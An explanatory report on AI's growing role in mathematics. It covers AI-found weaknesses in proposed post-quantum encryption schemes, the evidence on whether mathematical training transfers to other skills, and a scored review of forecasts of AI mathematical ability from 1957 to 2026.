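These programs reached users quickly because the evaluator could score exactly what Google wanted to improve, and Google owned the machines. Nobody had to prove that the scheduling rule was optimal. Manderscheid's claim about understanding is too strong if taken literally, because a company can measure that a program saves time without being able to explain why. But someone who wants to adapt the idea to a different problem needs to know more than that it worked once.

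### Cryptography

New mathematics could affect encryption much faster than it affects medicine or engineering, because an attacker may only need to run a program. Defenders have more to do, because many applications and devices ship with their own encryption and an organisation has to update each one separately, as the company QuSecure explains in MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method exists.

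The main long-term worry has been quantum computers, which could break some widely used encryption if they become powerful enough. In 2024 the American standards institute NIST published replacements designed to resist quantum attacks. One, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key, and another, ML-DSA, provides digital signatures. Both rely on hard problems about lattices.

More than half of the human traffic handled by the internet company Cloudflare in October 2025 used post-quantum encryption, according to its *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). These connections commonly combine ML-KEM with an older method, so an attacker would have to break both. A practical attack on ML-KEM would still remove their protection against a future quantum computer.

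#### A scheme withdrawn in 2026

AI has already affected one proposed standard. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that NIST was considering. An Anthropic researcher had developed the attack with the model Claude Mythos Preview, and the company had told HAWK's designers about it in June. CyberScoop reports that the attack halves the scheme's effective key strength, so its keys would have to be twice as long to give the same security. The attack did not affect any software in use.

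The designers then withdrew HAWK from the standardization process, according to the security company Keyfactor. AI-assisted mathematics had a practical effect quickly in this case because nobody had to build anything. Finding the weakness before adoption also spared organisations the cost of replacing the scheme later.

#### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems, based on work by unreleased versions of Claude. One describes a quantum method for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, but it improves on earlier methods only for versions much larger than those in the standards.

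The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found that at the sizes people use, the new method needs far more computing power than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. MeriTalk reports that Cloudflare's researchers also said the method would need quantum hardware far beyond anything that exists. As with ETH, the crossover is out of reach, at least for this version of the method.

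The papers may still influence which schemes people choose. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes them more efficient. Kiến Thức's *Claude phát hiện điểm yếu trong mã hóa hậu lượng tử* reports that the new method slightly weakens long-term confidence in this structure, while the other three papers support lattices without it. Anthropic, the review group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advise organisations to keep moving to post-quantum encryption. The review group and the centre also recommend designing systems that let organisations replace an algorithm quickly. American agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031.

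Anthropic shared the findings with outside cryptographers and the US government before publication and released the proofs, according to More's *Anthropic's Claude AI finds flaws in post-quantum encryption*. Such proofs need careful reading because nobody can try the method. "You can't just use a machine and check it," Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits said in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*. On 31 July Daniel Simon, a pioneer of quantum computing, had circulated a draft of an algorithm that would have threatened lattice cryptography much more seriously. According to Keyfactor, three other researchers proved about two weeks later that his argument could not lead to an efficient solution.

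#### Reports of an unpublished result

In early December the Washington Post reported that technology firms were speeding up their encryption upgrades after warnings from the National Security Agency about an unpublished AI discovery in mathematics. AIAIAI.FYI, which summarises the story, labels it a rumour. Anthropic's four papers were already public by then, so the report is presumably about something else. The summary does not name a discovery, company or encryption method.

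Scott Aaronson said in late November that he was "virtually certain" AI companies had cryptographic "bombshells", citing several reliable sources. He may have had the four papers in mind, since Anthropic had already presented its findings at a closed meeting at MIT that month. Two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and government agencies on whether advanced AI could break encryption, but their request is not evidence that an attack exists. No AI company has announced a practical break of encryption in wide use.

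### Whether mathematical skill carries over

AI systems could also have an impact outside mathematics if training on mathematics makes them better at other work. To measure this effect, researchers have to compare models that differ only in their mathematical training. Comparing the scores of successive models can't isolate it, because a newer model usually has more computing power and more training in every subject.

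In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not made similar gains in other areas. They then trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics alone. The copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well on other kinds of tasks, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost some of their general ability.

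Carry-over therefore seems to depend on the training method. Because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, the favourable result is probably more relevant. But the model was small by today's standards, and doing well on benchmark questions is easier than doing useful laboratory work.

OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* reports that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that the company had not trained specifically for mathematics. This suggests that broad training can produce mathematical skill. It doesn't show whether mathematical training would help a model with biology or law, although the proof is sometimes taken as evidence of general ability.

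GPT-6 Astra did much better in physics than in mathematics on OpenProblemBench, but probably because the physics problems were easier, so the difference doesn't measure how well mathematical ability carries over to physics. The result does suggest that an AI model that is strong in mathematics can extend a recent theoretical construction in physics. Experimental physics also requires measurements, which reasoning can't replace.

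Progress in mathematics should carry over most strongly to verified software, where a programmer uses a system such as Lean to prove that a program does what it should. These proofs are mathematical, like those for con-leche and con-ron, two of the programs that checked the Riemann proof. The difficulty is again in stating correctly what to prove. A sorting program should return its input in order, but if the specification requires only an ordered list, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it.

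AI models also find faults in ordinary software. AIAIAI.FYI lists an 18-year-old flaw, found by models from Google and Anthropic, in code that many computers use to start up. Developers merged a fix on 15 October, but on 1 December manufacturers were still releasing updates for one computer model after another. This delay came after the AI's work was done. It isn't clear whether mathematical training helped the AI models find the flaw.

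The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is a direct but small gain for AI research, and Google measured it itself. It came from searching for faster programs, not from proving theorems. Majdoddin's work on 3-SAT is closer to a test of mathematical skill in computer science. He writes that Claude searched the literature, developed proofs, wrote the scripts and drafted the text, while he posed the questions and decided what to claim. He doesn't compare the time this took with the time it would have taken without Claude. Most AI research is less suited to this approach than his paper was, because researchers have to test by experiment whether a new training method works.

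## Predictions compared with what happened

Forecasts about computers and mathematics go back to the 1950s. The early ones were decades too optimistic, but most of the forecasts since 2021 discussed here were too cautious. People who warn against AI hype often argue that early demonstrations lead people to expect too much, which fits the early forecasts but not most of the recent ones.

### The Logic Theorist

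Allen Newell and Herbert Simon conceived the Logic Theorist in December 1955. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* describes it as the first heuristic problem-solving program, meaning that it searched by rules of thumb. It proved theorems in propositional logic, which covers "and", "or", "not" and "implies". According to Fandom, it eventually proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*.

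One theorem in *Principia* is that if p implies not-p, then not-p. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not-p or q", and one of its axioms is that "p or p" implies p. Replacing p with not-p in this axiom gives "not-p or not-p" implies not-p. By the definition, "not-p or not-p" is the same as "p implies not-p", so this is the theorem. To prove it, the program had to find the right axiom and the right replacement.

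All of these theorems were already known. One can also test any statement in propositional logic by checking every combination of true and false, which is impossible in most of mathematics. Simon never claimed otherwise, and he recalled, in a passage quoted by History of Information, that he and his colleagues used *Principia* largely because a copy "happened to sit in my bookshelf" and that they did not intend to contribute to logic.

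On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon told a banquet of operations researchers that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". He also predicted that a computer would be chess champion by then. The lecture was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) notes that a computer did not beat Garry Kasparov in a match until 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

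Fortune (1958) was more careful and wrote only that a computer might "someday" prove a new theorem. That turned out to be true, but the prediction gave no date. A *Letter to the Editor* responding to Simon and Newell offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions."

### The Robbins conjecture

The first good candidate for the theorem came in October 1996. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory had a program called EQP, which derives new equations from old ones. After about eight days it proved a conjecture from the 1930s by Herbert Robbins about the laws of "or" and "not". Robbins had proposed this equation, in which + means "or" and n means "not":

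```
n( n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) ) = x
```

The equation is easy to check for true and false values. If x is true, both inner sums are true, their negations are false, and the left side is true. If x is false, one of the inner sums is false, and the left side is false too. The hard question was whether this equation, together with the rules that the order and grouping of a sum don't matter, implies all the other laws of Boolean algebra. Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, had worked on it without success.

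If the Robbins conjecture counts as an important theorem, Simon and Newell were 29 years too optimistic. By a stricter standard, the first example might be the disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, which would make them more than 58 years too optimistic.

Little changed in most of mathematics after 1996. EQP suited problems that fit into a few short equations, whereas most research depends on long chains of definitions. Even on problems that suited it, the number of equations it could derive grew so fast that it had to discard most of them. Similar programs found further results in algebra and became useful for filling in small steps in formal proofs. But in Quanta Magazine, François Charton recalls that using machine learning for mathematics was still niche when he started in 2019, and Tao says AI only became useful for many different tasks in 2025.

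### The Q* reports

In November 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that several of the company's researchers had warned the board in a letter of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The report relied on two anonymous sources (Fortune, 2023), and Reuters had not seen the letter. The discovery was a model called Q*, which did mathematics at the level of grade-school pupils. According to the Reuters text in Slashdot's *OpenAI Researchers Warned Board of AI Breakthrough Ahead of CEO Ouster*, its success on tests at that level made researchers "very optimistic".

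Several experts objected to drawing large conclusions from AI solving school problems. In *AGI hype* (2023), Katie Collins of the University of Cambridge contrasted such problems with the mathematics that wins Fields Medals. Wenda Li of the University of Edinburgh thought that researchers still lacked the algorithms and architectures needed to make AI reliable at mathematics (OODA Loop). In *About that OpenAI breakthrough*, Gary Marcus mocked the leap from performing like school pupils to "next year, it will take over the world!", though he added that it was still an empirical question.

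These objections were fair, since success on school problems is weak evidence of research ability. But AI systems progressed from one to the other sooner than many readers would have guessed. Ten months after the Q* reports, UW News (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1 had made large gains on an olympiad qualifying exam. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture came 30 months after the Q* reports. The sceptics gave no dates, so we can't tell whether they were wrong or by how many years.

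Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors* identified two obstacles. A model could not practise at scale without an automatic way to check its answers, and it would have to learn from failed attempts while still working on a problem. The first obstacle soon mattered much less, because developers rewarded models for answers that a program could check. The article said the second would probably require a fundamental change in architecture. Developers made substantial progress without one by letting models write out their failed attempts and continue from there.

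In The Conversation's *Why OpenAI developing an artificial intelligence that's good at maths is such a big deal*, a researcher doubted that a system trained only on patterns in existing mathematics could ever create anything new. He then acknowledged that his argument was flawed because the best human mathematicians also learned from existing mathematics.

### The MATH benchmark

The best-documented case of overly cautious forecasting dates from August 2021, when the best score on the MATH benchmark was 6.9%. Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released MATH, commissioned forecasts of the best score on 30 June in each of the next four years. The forecasters expected 12.7% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress.

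Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that a new result of 50.3% came out on 30 June 2022, about three years earlier than the forecasters had predicted.

The first error was so large partly because of luck. Until that day the best score was still about 7%, so if the result had come out one day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good track record, for a forecast for 2026. The group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3% by then, which would have been too pessimistic even if the result had come out a day later.

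A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who used such cases as a guide would have allowed for a much larger jump.

However, the forecasters overestimated progress on recognising images altered to fool the system. A year later, Steinhardt had nearly corrected the error on MATH. His own central estimate for the June 2023 score was slightly above the actual result of 69.6% (Steinhardt (2023), *AI forecasting two years in*). In a separate tournament, AI experts made better forecasts for 2024 than generalists with strong track records, some of whom had missed the news of the 50.3% result.

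### An olympiad gold medal

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, disagreed in November 2021 about how likely an AI system was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put the probability at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at more than 16%. Google and OpenAI systems reached gold level in July 2025, and Christiano agreed that the prediction of a gold medal had come true.

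Yudkowsky's prediction was better, though he had not said that a gold medal was likely. Christiano worked out in advance how much the outcome should count. If you trusted both equally beforehand and took Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%, a gold medal should make you trust him twice as much as Christiano, who gave it 8%. Without a gold medal, you should have trusted Christiano only about 10% more than Yudkowsky, since 0.92/0.84 is roughly 1.10. Christiano added that neither of them had thought about the question very carefully, so a smaller adjustment would also be reasonable.

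Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem, which he usually defined as number 6. He reasoned that a machine might win gold in a year when most of the problems suited it, while the hardest ones remained out of reach. In 2025, both gold-level systems failed to solve problem 6.

Other people expected a gold medal sooner. A prediction market had put the chance at 58% before someone pushed it down to 40% soon after Christiano's post, so some traders had thought gold more likely than not. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another bet on it. Mathematicians seem to have been more sceptical. Quanta Magazine reports that the results shocked them because few had expected the programs to get that good so quickly.

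### FrontierMath and the interviews of 2024

When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, Tao expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved by AI for at least several years. By September 2026, models had solved nearly all the problems, even in the harder Tier 4. If "several" means three or more, his estimate was at least a year too long.

Epoch AI also interviewed Tao, Timothy Gowers, Richard Borcherds and the olympiad expert Evan Chen about the future of mathematical research. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in "about ten years or so", but stressed his uncertainty. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, but expected it to be useful for help with formalizing proofs within about five. OpenAI formalized its Navier–Stokes result less than two years after the interview.

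Whether Tao was wrong about unassisted research depends on what counts as unassisted. OpenAI says that most of its October 2026 results came from a single prompt, but people generally still choose the questions and explain the answers. Tao also correctly pointed out that mathematicians publish only their best proofs, so a model sees few of the failed attempts from which a doctoral student learns. Reinforcement learning partly avoided this problem by letting models make failed attempts of their own.

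Forecasts from other sources erred in the same direction. A table of expert predictions in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* gives 2027 for matching the top Putnam competitors and 2037 for proving theorems worthy of a top journal. In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer its author considered this wrong, then found the case more ambiguous than she had assumed. Gowers would have recommended the unit distance proof to such a journal, but the prediction was about publication.

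### The forecasts side by side

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 1957 | Simon and Newell | Computer proves "an important new mathematical theorem" by 1967 | Robbins conjecture in 1996, or unit distance in 2026 | 29 or 58 years too optimistic |
| Aug 2021 | Forecasters paid by Steinhardt | 52% on MATH in June 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | About 3 years too cautious |
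| Nov 2021 | Christiano | 8% chance that AI "gets gold" by 2025 | Gold level in July 2025 | No single date predicted |
| Nov 2021 | Yudkowsky | "at least 16%" for the same event | Gold level in July 2025 | No single date predicted |
| By 2023 | Experts listed in Asterisk | Putnam in 2027 | Top human score beaten in 2025 | About 2 years too cautious |
| By 2023 | Experts listed in Asterisk | Top-journal theorems in 2037 | Unit distance disproof in 2026 | About 11 years too cautious |
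| Nov 2023 | Letter described by Reuters | Q* could threaten humanity | No public evidence that Q* did | No date given |
| Nov 2024 | Tao | FrontierMath resists AI for several years | Tier 4 nearly solved in Sept 2026 | At least 1 year too cautious |
| Late 2024 | Tao | AI helps formalize papers within about 5 years | Long proof formalized in Sept 2026 | Up to 3 years too cautious |
| Late 2024 | Borcherds | AI overtakes human researchers in "about ten years or so" | Undecided | Unknown until about 2034 |
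| Jan 2026 | Planned Obsolescence | No AI paper in a top mathematics journal in 2026 | Proof of that quality in May 2026 | Probably too cautious |

### Capability and impact

Nearly every row is about capability, meaning what a system can do. Simon and Newell were much too optimistic, and the forecasters since 2021 were mostly too cautious. Predictions about impact are harder to score because they rarely come with a date or a number.

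Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them, but most still don't. They also said that computers would soon help managers with the vague problems they solve by judgement, where operations research had made little progress, but this took many decades. If Reuters' sources described it correctly, the Q* letter was another warning, based on a small demonstration, of a large effect.

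AI's impact can also exceed expectations. *Hurtling through 2026* is by a forecaster who had earlier predicted that annualized AI revenue would roughly triple to $17 billion in 2025. Revenue reached about $30.5 billion by the count used to score the forecast, although the starting figure may have been too low.

Chen predicted in 2024 that AI would make it easier to enter an unfamiliar field of mathematics, and this effect is already visible. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine that he and his colleagues used AlphaEvolve to get results in a day or two that might have taken an expert a few months, often in fields outside their expertise. Chen also expected AI to uncover many mistakes in mathematical work, and it soon found many in FrontierMath. He was more optimistic about AI's ability to generate conjectures than the evidence so far supports, since GPT-6 Astra found none of the rules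 required by qtBench.

Two other effects were missing from Epoch AI's account of the interviews, and could not have been predicted from a forecast of benchmark scores. Joel David Hamkins of the University of Notre Dame has stopped setting the homework he used to assign, because students hand in answers written by AI. He also despairs of the "ocean of slop" that journals receive.

### What these cases can establish

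A few counterexamples refute the rule that early demonstrations always overstate what comes next, but they can't show how often early demonstrations do so. People remember spectacular failures, and a different selection of cases could make forecasters look much better or much worse.

The recent forecasts for MATH, the olympiad and FrontierMath also overlap, because all three depended on how fast language models would improve at reasoning. Someone who misjudged that would probably get all three wrong, and those errors would be closer to one mistake than to three independent ones.

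Some outcomes have no clear date because people disagree about what counts as important or new. For example, OpenAI announced a better estimate of how tightly spheres can fit together in very high dimensions, but the mathematician Stephen Miller told Scientific American that its central argument came from a 2016 paper of his.

Larger sets of forecasts reduce selection bias. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions whose answers were known by then. It found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to predict faster progress than occurred, the opposite of their later error on MATH. The AI Digest asked survey participants to predict AI progress in 2025 before the results were known, so nobody could choose the questions with hindsight. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses their answers, though one year is a short record.

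In Quanta Magazine's spring 2026 article, Daniel Litt said he would be shocked if AI did not produce mathematics better than every human's, by many measures, within 20 years. But Igor Pak thought that some major problems, such as whether numbers like π + e can be written as fractions, would stay open for centuries and that AI would make no progress on them. Tao said in the same article that current systems were "nowhere near the Mount Everests of math". About seven months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, with Alpöge choosing the direction.

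Differences in method could plausibly explain the whole record. EQP's search became unmanageable outside a narrow class of problems, while language models kept improving as developers added data, computing power and better training. If so, a demonstration is a good sign if the same method keeps working on a larger scale, but this is easier to see afterwards. In 2021 the paid forecasters expected progress to speed up and still underestimated it.
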